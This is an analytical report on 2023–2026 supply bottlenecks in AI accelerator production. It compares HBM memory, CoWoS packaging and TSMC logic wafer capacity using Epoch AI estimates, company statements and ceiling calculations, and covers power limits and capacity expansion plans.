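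Sales figures leave out accelerators that companies have built but not yet sold. To include them, Epoch AI divides the value of Nvidia's and AMD's inventories by the manufacturing cost per unit. It also adds accelerators that export rules made unsaleable. In 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a model for the Chinese market. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per unit, that comes to 600,000–700,000 units. Press reports gave the same range, which is some evidence that the cost estimates are sound.

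Epoch AI then shifts the volumes earlier, by ten weeks for logic and eight for memory and packaging. It counts a logic wafer when TSMC finishes it, because its estimate of logic supply comes from TSMC's revenue on finished wafers. It counts packaging when an accelerator enters the line, because analysts report packaging supply as capacity.

Three formulas, including the earlier one for packaging, convert accelerators into components:

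logic wafers = accelerators / (sets of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = accelerators / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = accelerators × GB per accelerator × price per GB / packaging yield

A "set" is the number of logic dies in one accelerator, which is two for the B300.

The world supply of each component needs a separate estimate. For example, TSMC reported $10.08 billion of revenue from its 5 nm family in the last quarter of 2025. At $17,500 per wafer, that is 576,000 wafers, and if TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity, the world total is 640,000. Epoch AI derives its figures for TSMC's 3 nm wafers in the same way, and they were 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in each quarter of 2025.

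For packaging, Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. To estimate total HBM revenue, it divides one memory maker's HBM revenue by that company's market share. For example, if Micron earned $2 billion from HBM and had a fifth of the market, the whole market would be $10 billion. It then checks that the quarterly estimates add up to roughly the annual market totals Micron has published, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

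### Late 2025, if every accelerator were a B300

The calculation is simpler if all the HBM and CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2025 goes to one model, the B300, although Nvidia, Google and other companies actually divided it among many models. Epoch AI estimates the HBM market that quarter at $11.2 billion and CoWoS capacity at about 66,000 wafers a month, or 198,000 for the quarter.

Epoch AI uses a central price of $15 per GB for HBM3E, the type of memory in the B300. Its central yield for Blackwell's logic dies is 60%. Its range for packaging yield is 65–95%, and this example uses 90%. Wafer geometry gives 62 logic dies or 16 packages per wafer.

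The memory in one B300 costs 288 GB × $15 per GB, or $4,320. With 10% of packages lost, each working accelerator requires $4,800 of HBM, so the HBM market can supply 2.33 million accelerators. A packaging wafer produces 16 × 0.9, or 14.4, working accelerators. A logic wafer has 31 pairs of dies and produces enough for 31 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 16.7, working accelerators.

| Component | Supply in the quarter | Needed per working B300 | Ceiling |
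|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $11.2 billion | $4,800 | 2.33 million |
| CoWoS packaging | 198,000 wafers | 0.069 wafers | 2.85 million |
| 5 nm logic | 640,000 wafers | 0.060 wafers | 10.7 million |

Memory is the bottleneck. At 2.33 million accelerators, the packaging lines would be 82% full and the logic would take 22% of the world's 5 nm wafers. The result was similar for the real mix of models. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 97% of the HBM and 84% of the CoWoS capacity.

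The logic ceiling of 10.7 million assumes that accelerator designers could buy every 5 nm wafer in the world. If other customers' contracts had limited them to 20% of those wafers, the ceiling would have been 2.14 million, and logic would have been the bottleneck instead of memory. The example therefore shows that foundries made plenty of 5 nm wafers, but not how many the designers could have bought.

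A lower packaging yield reduces all three ceilings by the same proportion, so it does not change their order. At a 65% yield, output would fall to about 1.7 million and memory would still be the limit.

### Changing the memory per accelerator

The answer does change with the amount of memory. The earlier B200 has 192 GB in eight shorter stacks. They take up the same area on the interposer, so the packaging ceiling stays at 2.85 million.

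| Memory per accelerator | Memory ceiling | Output | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 GB | 3.50 million | 2.85 million | Packaging |
| 236 GB | 2.85 million | 2.85 million | Both |
| 288 GB | 2.33 million | 2.33 million | Memory |
| 384 GB | 1.75 million | 1.75 million | Memory |

The last row corresponds to 16-high stacks of the same DRAM dies. Nvidia's move from the B200 to the B300 alone shifted the bottleneck from packaging to memory, at least with these inputs. Below 236 GB, removing memory from the design makes each accelerator weaker without increasing the number that can be produced.

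The B300 result is less certain than it appears in the table because it depends on the price of HBM. Memory is the bottleneck only if HBM costs more than about $12.30 per GB. Epoch AI's range for HBM3E is above that, at $14–17, but its range for HBM in general is $10–20. At $10, the $11.2 billion would represent 50% more memory, and packaging would be the bottleneck.

The number of packages per wafer matters just as much. At 13, the result of the rougher formula for interposers, the packaging ceiling would be 2.32 million, slightly below the memory ceiling. No die yield in Epoch AI's range makes logic the bottleneck. Even at 40%, there would be enough wafers for 7.1 million accelerators. We can therefore be confident that logic was not the bottleneck, provided that designers could outbid other buyers for wafers, but less confident about whether memory or packaging was scarcer.

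### Where the estimates are weak

TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so the year-end figures come from analysts. The straight line between them assumes that capacity grew steadily. If several new lines opened in the same month, the estimate would be too high before that month and too low after it. An estimate that is too low could make supply look tight in a quarter when it was not.

Measuring HBM in dollars makes it hard to separate price from volume. Suppose the price rises from $15 to $18 per GB while the market stays at $11.2 billion. Memory makers have then delivered a sixth less memory, and the ceiling on B300 production falls from 2.33 million to 1.94 million units. An analyst who kept using $15 would miss the drop. This problem was modest in 2025, when prices were fairly steady, but it is serious for 2026 because memory prices have jumped.

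Epoch AI also makes assumptions about inventories. AMD's accounts do not separate accelerators from its other products, so Epoch AI assumes that accelerators make up 15–70% of AMD's inventory. For Nvidia, it assumes that HBM makes up 30–70% of the raw materials attributable to accelerators. These assumptions matter most in the last quarter of 2025, where Epoch AI places most of Nvidia's year-end stock.

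Epoch AI subtracts the four designers' use from world supply and labels the remainder "Other". This may include unused capacity, but it also covers purchases by companies outside the dataset, stocks held by partners such as Broadcom, and errors in the estimates. A large remainder therefore does not necessarily mean that a component was plentiful. In the last quarter of 2024, the HBM remainder was about $2.65 billion, over a third of the market, but at least about half of it was demand from Chinese companies, which were stockpiling before US export controls took effect. Epoch AI calculates that Samsung's shipments to them in December alone were worth $1.3–1.7 billion.

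Epoch AI accounts for known uncertainties by running the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Actual use cannot exceed supply, but Epoch AI reports about a 5% chance that the four designers' estimated HBM use exceeds estimated supply for 2025 as a whole, and about a 0% chance for CoWoS. It considers the annual totals more reliable than the quarterly ones because timing errors mostly move components from one quarter to the next.

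The annual totals also agree with outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. Their estimates for Google in 2025 differ more, at 81,000 and 96,000 wafers respectively, possibly because JP Morgan includes other Broadcom customers. Analysts read the same supply-chain reports, so their estimates may share some errors.

A high share of supply is only indirect evidence of a bottleneck. The four designers could use 97% of one component's supply while a different component limited their production, and a component could be the bottleneck at 84% if companies outside the dataset used the rest. Epoch AI also tracks only memory, packaging and logic. If substrates ran out, the estimated shares of all three would fall, and the dataset would not show why.

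### Why Epoch AI has published different shares

Epoch AI estimated in an earlier analysis that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity, over 90% of HBM and about 12% of advanced logic in 2025. Its current methodology gives about 87%, 90% and 10%.

For logic, most of the difference comes from the period. The earlier analysis started from accelerators made in 2025 and assumed that TSMC had produced their logic 16 weeks before shipment. It therefore compared them with wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, some 3.2–3.5 million in all. The current method assumes a lag of ten weeks and counts the components that designers used in calendar 2025, including those for accelerators sold in early 2026. TSMC's output was growing, so the later period has more wafers, about 3.8 million. Dividing the same number of accelerator wafers by this larger total would reduce 12% to about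 10.5%. (Epoch AI's list of frequently asked questions gives a third lag, 12 weeks.)

The HBM market also grew between the two periods, from $31.6 billion to about $35 billion, yet the designers' share barely changed, so the current method must attribute more memory to them. One reason is that it assumes 70% of Nvidia's unfinished accelerators already contained memory, up from half in the earlier analysis. It also counts components for accelerators that Google and Amazon had in production at the end of the year, which the earlier analysis left out. It estimates these by projecting the two companies' sales in early 2026 and assigning part of the components to 2025.

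Accelerators took around a tenth of the logic supply but nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and none of these revisions changes that contrast. The revisions do make differences of a few percentage points between memory and packaging hard to interpret.

### Several shortages at once

Epoch AI describes all three components as having been in tight supply since 2023, even though only the component with the lowest ceiling sets output. One likely reason is that suppliers consider each other's capacity when planning their own. A packaging company that expects memory to limit output to 2.3 million accelerators has little reason to build lines for 5 million, so the ceilings tend to stay close together.

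When the ceilings set by different components are close, easing one shortage soon makes another component the bottleneck. In the B300 example, 50% more HBM would raise the memory ceiling to 3.5 million, but output would grow by only 22%, to 2.85 million, because packaging would then be the limit. The rest of the new memory would go into storage. Doubling output would take twice as much memory and 64% more packaging.

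Two components can also limit production together if designers sell more than one model. With the supply in the example, Nvidia could make 2.33 million B300s and leave some packaging capacity unused. It could instead make about 1.3 million B300s and 1.55 million B200s, which would use up all the memory and packaging. More packaging would then let Nvidia make more accelerators with less memory in each, while more memory would let it replace B200s with B300s. Extra supply of either would be useful, so neither is the only bottleneck.

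The bottleneck also determines how many accelerators of one kind a company gives up to make another. IFP estimates that making 100,000 of the older H200 could delay about 75,000 B200s if the supply of HBM3E is fixed. Both models use the same memory stacks, six in an H200 and eight in a B200, so the stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. If packaging were the bottleneck, the ratio would depend on how many of each fit on a wafer.

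IFP calls competition for an identical part "unit rivalry". Nvidia can redirect such parts from one model to another by itself. In "capacity rivalry", two models need different parts made on the same machines, such as the 8-high and 12-high versions of HBM3E. Shifting supply between them takes longer because the memory maker has to change its production plan first.

Suppliers' statements are a poor way to rank simultaneous shortages. IFP reports that demand for TSMC's 3 nm wafers was three times capacity in November 2025, and that Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory in December. Logic looks scarcer by these numbers, but the wafer demand includes chips for phones and PCs, the memory demand includes ordinary DRAM, and both may include orders that customers placed only to secure a larger allocation.

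Unused stock is better evidence of which component is the bottleneck. If tested logic dies pile up while HBM goes straight from the memory maker to the packaging line, more logic dies would not increase accelerator output. Design changes are also evidence, because a company rarely weakens or redesigns its best product to save a part it can easily buy. Nvidia's reported request for shorter HBM4 stacks may indicate that memory is scarce, and Google's reported turn to Intel's EMIB-T may indicate that packaging is. Memory can limit Nvidia in the same year that packaging limits Google, because Nvidia holds more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and Google has a much smaller allocation.

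## Which component limited accelerator output from 2023 to 2026

Packaging limited accelerator output from 2023 until early 2025, and memory became the main limit during 2025. In late 2026 both are in short supply, by amounts too similar to rank with confidence, and 3 nm logic wafers are almost as scarce.

### Packaging, 2023 to early 2025

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, orders for Nvidia's accelerators rose much faster than TSMC could add CoWoS lines. In July 2023 Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors that the company could not meet all customer demand for CoWoS. He planned to roughly double capacity and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024. That September Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and would take about a year and a half to catch up.

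Liu's remark is better evidence than a general complaint about tight supply, because he was admitting that TSMC's packaging business was holding back its wafer business, which earns far more.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses these analysts' estimates of CoWoS capacity:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth in the year (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
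| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

Capacity more than doubled in 2024, but customers still wanted more. By July 2024, Wei expected supply to stay tight through 2025 and hoped it would ease in 2026.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates cover the share of world supply that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used between them.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS | Share of HBM | World HBM market |
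|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% | $7.5 billion |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% | $6.5 billion |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% | $9.5 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% | $11.2 billion |

Around the turn of 2025, the four designers used nearly all packaging capacity, while over a third of the HBM in the last quarter of 2024 went to other buyers or into stock. This is the best numerical evidence for a packaging bottleneck, but it covers only two quarters. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD and Google used about 287,000 packaging wafers over 2024 as a whole. Nvidia's 187,000 were 53.4% of the world total, which implies a total of about 350,000. The three companies therefore used about 82%, before counting Amazon. Earlier in 2024, either the packaging lines had some spare capacity or other customers used it. For 2023 and most of 2024, the evidence that packaging was the bottleneck is therefore mainly TSMC's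 own statements.

Liu's timetable was quite accurate. It ran a year and a half from September 2023, to March 2025, and the four designers' share of CoWoS fell from 99% in the first quarter of 2025 to 83% in the second.

In October 2025, TSMC's management still described both wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. That is compatible with a share of 84%, because CoWoS-L stayed scarce even when CoWoS-S did not.

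### Memory, from 2025

The designers' share of HBM purchases jumped from 64% to 85% at the start of 2025 partly because the market shrank. Their purchases rose only from about $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion, while the total fell by $1 billion as Chinese companies that had stockpiled HBM in December bought less. If the market had stayed at $7.5 billion, the designers' share would have been about 74%.

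Between the first and last quarters of 2025, the four designers' memory purchases grew by about $5.3 billion while the whole market grew by $4.7 billion, so the designers took all of the additional memory and some that had previously gone to others.

Nvidia's HBM use rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, and its share of the market rose from 46% to 69%. All other buyers' combined use rose from $9.6 billion to $10.7 billion, but use by buyers outside the four designers fell from $5.9 billion to $3.5 billion. Nvidia needed so much partly because a B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100.

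The 97% figure for the last quarter depends heavily on how Epoch AI dates Nvidia's year-end stocks, so it could be several points too high. But HBM use was already higher than CoWoS use in the third quarter, at 92% of supply compared with 86%. For the whole of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers together accounted for 90% of the HBM market. TrendForce's estimates, which Epoch AI cites as a check, put them at 95%, with Nvidia alone at 68%.

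If anything, these shares understate how scarce usable memory was. The world total includes Samsung's stacks, but Nvidia did not approve Samsung's 12-high HBM3E until about September 2025, so extra output from Samsung before then could not be used in B300s.

Memory makers said they were sold out well before memory became the limit. Micron said in March 2024 that it had sold its HBM for that year and allocated most of its 2025 supply. Packaging was scarcer than memory at the time, so Micron's full order book was weak evidence of a memory bottleneck in 2024, though stronger evidence of one in 2025.

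TSMC's advanced logic lines were also busy in both years, but mostly with other products. The four designers used about 7% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined.

### Component spending

Spending on accelerator components more than doubled in 2025, and HBM accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase.

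| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6-fold |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1-fold |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 1.9-fold |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | 2.4-fold |

The quarterly total rose from $3.2 billion at the start of 2024 to $17.4 billion at the end of 2025, when Nvidia alone spent $13.4 billion. HBM prices were fairly steady over this period, so most of the growth in HBM spending came from buying more memory and newer, more expensive types.

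### What the companies said in 2026

TSMC has complained about shortages all year, but its descriptions of them have varied. After the annual shareholders' meeting in June, Wei called supply "a little bit tight" and said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six weeks later, he said the gap between demand and supply was "so big" that the company was working very hard to narrow it (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026) reported from the same call that the gap was far larger than outsiders imagined. The market probably did not change that much in six weeks, so Wei's choice of words is a poor measure of the shortage.

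On the July call, an analyst also asked whether Intel's EMIB-T threatened TSMC. Wei answered that packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed the alternative because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. Extra packaging at Intel could increase TSMC's wafer sales only if some customers could get more wafers than they could have packaged. The remark is not conclusive, because Wei had a reason to sound relaxed about a competitor, but chief executives rarely volunteer that their own service is holding customers back.

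Since then, reports have covered wafers and packaging together. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that all three were in short supply and that Nvidia and Apple were still taking most of the capacity. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Wei said in October that the gap in wafer supply was still large. Customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded, and he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

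DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported on 23 November that Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive who also heads Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, said advanced wafer capacity remained short of demand. This is the most recent statement, but it deserves the least weight because Hou made it at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to support confidence in the economy after bad news about AI in the markets.

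TSMC benefits when people believe its capacity is scarce, because scarcity strengthens its position in negotiations and justifies a capital budget of $60–64 billion for 2026. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) quotes supply-chain sources who said the company was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly. But a supplier that admits to a long shortage encourages customers to try Intel or Samsung. TSMC also assumes that its customers' combined requests overstate demand. Wei said in July that he believed each customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive about demand. The shortage he described is therefore probably smaller than the combined orders would imply, but still large by TSMC's own assessment.

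SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold its 2026 HBM. Micron said the same in December, and Samsung in January 2026. In May 2026 Epoch AI described all three memory makers as effectively sold out and reported that the memory bottleneck was expected to last through 2027.

Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, like TSMC, benefit from talk of scarcity, and their benefit is more immediate because they have been raising prices. Their customers' behavior is more convincing evidence of a shortage. Large buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A buyer would hardly offer to fund a supplier's factory unless it expected to run short of memory otherwise.

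Profit margins are also evidence that memory is very scarce. Wei said in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was 67.7%. At 86%, a company sells its products for about seven times what they cost to make, compared with about three times at TSMC. Memory companies ordinarily earn much lower margins.

When a supplier holds its prices down and allocates its output among customers, a shortage affects how much each customer receives rather than the supplier's margin, so TSMC's lower margin does not mean that logic is less scarce. Wei said that his customers could not survive price increases of four or five times, and he promised in June not to raise prices recklessly, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026).

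Nvidia has the opposite interest, because its investors want to hear that it has secured enough parts. In November Colette Kress, its finance chief and then also interim chief executive, said that the company's supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to about 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

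Nvidia's spending commitments suggest that it is worried about supply. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports $540 billion in commitments to suppliers and customers, of which $390 billion is apparently for supply. Nvidia's cost of sales is now about $29 billion a quarter, so $390 billion would cover more than three years at the current rate. The commitments don't show which component Nvidia is most worried about, but its reported request for shorter HBM4 stacks and its tests of Rubin Ultra with less memory both suggest that it is HBM.

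Despite these limits, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% in a year. CoWoS capacity was only about 55% higher than a year earlier when the accelerators in those sales went into packaging, assuming it grew steadily between the analysts' year-end estimates. Higher prices, more networking equipment, a larger share of the packaging lines for Nvidia and work by outside packaging firms could all explain the difference. The analysts may also have underestimated the expansion.

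### Rough ceilings for the third quarter of 2026

We can roughly check these statements with the method used earlier for late 2025, treating every accelerator made in the third quarter of 2026 as a Rubin, with 288 GB of memory, two 3 nm logic dies and 16 packages to a wafer.

For packaging, linear interpolation between the year-end estimates gives about 270,000 CoWoS wafers in the quarter. At a 98% yield, that is enough for 4.2 million accelerators.

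By Bernstein's estimates, Samsung and SK Hynix had combined HBM revenue of $16.3 billion. If Micron kept its second-quarter share of 18%, the whole market was worth about $20 billion.

TSMC earned 33% of its wafer revenue from 3 nm logic. Wafers bring in roughly 85% of its total revenue, which was $46.7 billion, so 3 nm wafers brought in about $13 billion. Epoch AI's price estimate of $20,000 per wafer implies that TSMC shipped about 650,000 of them. Under a SemiAnalysis forecast cited by IFP, AI chips would use 60% of these wafers, or 390,000. At a die yield of 60%, each wafer has enough good dies for about 18 accelerators.

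| Component | Supply in the quarter | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| HBM at $18 per GB | $20 billion | 3.8 million |
| CoWoS packaging | 270,000 wafers | 4.2 million |
| HBM at $15 per GB | $20 billion | 4.5 million |
| 3 nm logic, AI share only | 390,000 wafers | 7.1 million |

Memory was the limit if HBM cost more than about $16 per GB on average; otherwise packaging was. Epoch AI used $15 for HBM3E in 2025, and memory prices have risen since, so memory was probably the limit. The margin is small, though, and the range in the CoWoS estimates alone moves the packaging ceiling by about 10% either way. Bernstein's revenue figures are also rough.

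A company with a small CoWoS allocation can also run out of packaging before memory, regardless of total world packaging capacity. This would explain why Wei said packaging was limiting his customers while Nvidia, which had the largest allocation, was looking for ways to use less memory.

Shortages of smaller parts could temporarily limit accelerator output without appearing in these estimates. On TSMC's October call, a Citigroup analyst asked about shortages of the insulating film in package substrates and of lasers for networking. Nvidia's substrate agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics a month later suggest that the company shared at least part of this concern.

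### Logic wafers

The case that logic is now the first limit on accelerator output has become much stronger since 2025. TSMC's 3 nm revenue roughly doubled from $6.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $13 billion a year later, and the company still could not fill its orders. Its 5 nm revenue barely grew, at around $11 billion in both quarters, which fits with its practice of converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it has kept adding 3 nm capacity, and in October it added another factory in Tainan, Taiwan, to its plans, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*.

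Accelerators now also compete for these wafers with other chips used for AI. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running other software, need many general-purpose processors as well as accelerators. Wei said in July that the companies designing these processors were almost all TSMC customers and used the same advanced processes, and that TSMC was working with its customers to divide wafers between the two kinds of chip. The 60% in the table includes these processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. If accelerators alone received less than about 36% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, the logic ceiling would fall below the packaging ceiling, and logic would be the bottleneck. At a wafer price of $25,000 instead of $20,000, the threshold would be 45%, and a share below either threshold is plausible.

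In the third quarter, however, most accelerators did not use 3 nm wafers. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion, less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the Blackwell accelerators that Nvidia was still selling use the 5 nm family. The assumption that every accelerator was a Rubin therefore overstates demand for 3 nm wafers in that quarter. It will become more accurate as Rubin replaces Blackwell, and logic could then become the limit even if TSMC expands on schedule.

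Amazon's experience suggests that logic was still partly a soft constraint in September. Chen reported that Amazon's chip designers had recently obtained more 3 nm capacity although 3 nm was sold out, so another customer presumably received less.

Advanced wafers are in short supply in late 2026, which affects many products besides accelerators. There is only weak evidence so far that this shortage limits accelerator output more than memory or packaging does. Wei's July remark about packaging suggests otherwise, as does Nvidia's effort to save memory, which would make little sense if Nvidia lacked the logic dies to go with it.

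### Power and data-centre space

Electricity could limit accelerator use before any of the three components does, since accelerators can't run without it. A rack of 72 B300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, or nearly 2 kilowatts per accelerator. The component supply of late 2025 would have allowed 2.33 million B300s in one quarter. Those would need about 4.5 gigawatts before cooling, about the output of four or five large nuclear reactors. At that rate, operators would need another 4.5 gigawatts every quarter, and more as output grows.

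Some of the largest buyers have named power as their main problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called it the single biggest constraint in mid-2025, ahead of chips. That November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a lack of power, and of finished buildings close to it, had replaced a lack of chips as the company's biggest issue, and that chips might sit in inventory because Microsoft could not plug them in. *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that Wei listed power as a bottleneck in June 2026, along with chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers.

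Nadella's remark is the best evidence for this view, because a company gains little by admitting that it has expensive chips it can't use. But Jassy and Nadella were both describing their own companies. An accelerator that Microsoft can't plug in still used HBM and packaging capacity, and a customer with a finished building would have bought it. A power shortage limits production only when buyers as a group postpone or cancel orders.

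TSMC has looked for signs of this, since it would be left with empty factories. Wei said in July that the company was checking data centres' buildings, locations and racks to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at data centres in the United States. He said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC was defending a record capital budget, so it would have found it awkward to report anything else. But it was also spending its own money based on those visits, which makes the claim more credible than a forecast from a company with nothing at stake.

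Nvidia's customers appear to have had room for the newest systems. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into operation in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took. Operators probably put these first Vera Rubin deliveries in their best-prepared buildings, so later racks may have to wait longer.

A general shortage of power would eventually leave Nvidia with unsold accelerators, and it would then order less from TSMC and the memory makers. In November 2026, however, Nvidia's sales were up 20% on the previous quarter, and it was raising its forecast and purchase commitments. Power shortages had delayed particular companies and sites by then, but they had not visibly reduced the number of accelerators the industry was making.

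## How quickly memory and packaging capacity can be added

A packaging line takes about a year from order to output, and a new memory chip factory takes two to three years. Companies can get some extra output sooner, but the quick methods either add little or take memory away from phones, PCs and servers. Most of the large DRAM factories now under construction will start producing in 2027 or 2028.

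### Four ways to make more

| Method | Time to extra output | Main cost | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise yield | Weeks to months | Engineering work | Little to gain once yield is high |
| Convert DRAM lines to HBM | About a year | TSV and stacking tools, and lost output of ordinary DRAM | The number of DRAM wafers |
| Add tools to an existing building | About a year | Tools | Free clean-room space |
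| Build a new fab | Two to three years, more on a new site | $10 billion or more | Permits, power and construction |

The times in the two middle rows are rough estimates that allow seven to nine months for the tools to arrive and a few more to install and test them.

Improving yield increases output without requiring more wafers. Raising the success rate per layer from 98% to 99% gives 13% more good 12-high stacks from the same dies. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan and that it had raised its target, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company gave no percentage, so outsiders can't tell how much further HBM4 yield can improve. Packaging yield is 98%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

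Memory makers can also move a line to a newer DRAM process that fits more data on each wafer. SK Hynix is doing this with its 1c process while it fills a new fab. *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* (박, 2026) reported that the company expected its DRAM shipments to grow by around 25% in the last quarter of 2026 alone, though some of that growth may have come from inventory. The company is less optimistic about the longer run. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) quotes its managers as saying that supply does not grow in proportion to investment and new fabs, because HBM uses more resources per bit and each new process adds fewer bits than the last.

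Converting a line to HBM produces no extra DRAM wafers, and each gigabyte of HBM gained costs about three of ordinary DRAM.

As a fifth option, accelerator designers can put less memory in each accelerator, which needs no new capacity. SK Hynix said customers were interested in shorter stacks as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply. A shorter stack can hold almost as much if each die holds more. With 4 GB dies, an 8-high stack holds 32 GB, 4 GB less than Rubin's 12-high stacks. But each stack still needs a base die, so TrendForce expects 8-high stacks to cost 10–20% more per gigabyte than 12-high ones, according to 박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*.

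### Memory fabs on the way

| Company | Project | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | Full capacity at the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | First Yongin fab, South Korea | Production increases during 2027 |
| Micron | First Idaho fab, United States | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan (an existing fab bought from PSMC) | Second half of 2027 |
| Samsung | P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 |
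| Micron | Second Idaho fab | End of 2028 |
| Micron | First New York fab | 2030 |

The SK Hynix dates come from its October 2026 results. Samsung and Micron announced their dates between November 2025 and January 2026 and may have changed them since.

SK Hynix's M15X is the best guide to how long a fab takes, because it is nearly finished. The company started building it in April 2024 on a site it already owned, and the fab will have taken about 32 months to reach full capacity. SK Hynix put the eventual cost at more than 20 trillion won (about $15 billion). A new site takes much longer. SK Hynix chose Yongin in 2019 but began building its first fab there only in early 2025, after years of disputes over permits and water.

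Micron's purchase in Taiwan is the fastest of the large projects because the building and clean room already existed. The company expected useful output less than two years after announcing the deal. However, few empty clean rooms are for sale, and a buyer still has to replace most of the tools.

None of these projects is for HBM alone. The dates in the table are the earliest possible ones for HBM buyers, since stacking and customer approval come afterwards.

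### TSMC's packaging plans

Information about TSMC's CoWoS plans comes mostly from toolmakers and the Taiwanese press. In July 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reported market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. In September, TechNews gave a target of 260,000 a month by 2028, double an estimated 130,000 at the end of 2026. The source used here for the TechNews target is AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an English summary drafted with AI.

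These two targets are compatible. To meet both, TSMC would have to add capacity for 70,000 wafers a month in 2027 and another 60,000 in 2028. Estimates of current capacity differ more. The analysts whose estimates Epoch AI uses expected 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, so TechNews's starting point is 18–44% higher. With this much disagreement about the current month, a target for 2028 can only be approximate.

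TSMC would probably reach 200,000 only late in 2027. Chen reported that toolmakers were still waiting in July for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders, and that delivery took at least seven to nine months. A machine ordered in August 2026 would therefore arrive between March and May 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would then have to install it and test its output. If capacity grows evenly from 130,000 to 200,000 during 2027, it will average 165,000 for the year.

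Larger packages would absorb part of this growth. The 130,000 wafers can carry 2.08 million 3.5-reticle packages, while 200,000 wafers can carry only 1.8 million 5.5-reticle packages. Total interposer area would still rise by about 35%, compared with a 54% rise in the number of wafers.

By late October the wait for tools was still about eight months, and TSMC was considering raising its CoWoS prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TSMC had not confirmed the plan. A 20% increase would hardly affect demand, because it would add only about $210 to a package that costs $1,060 to assemble.

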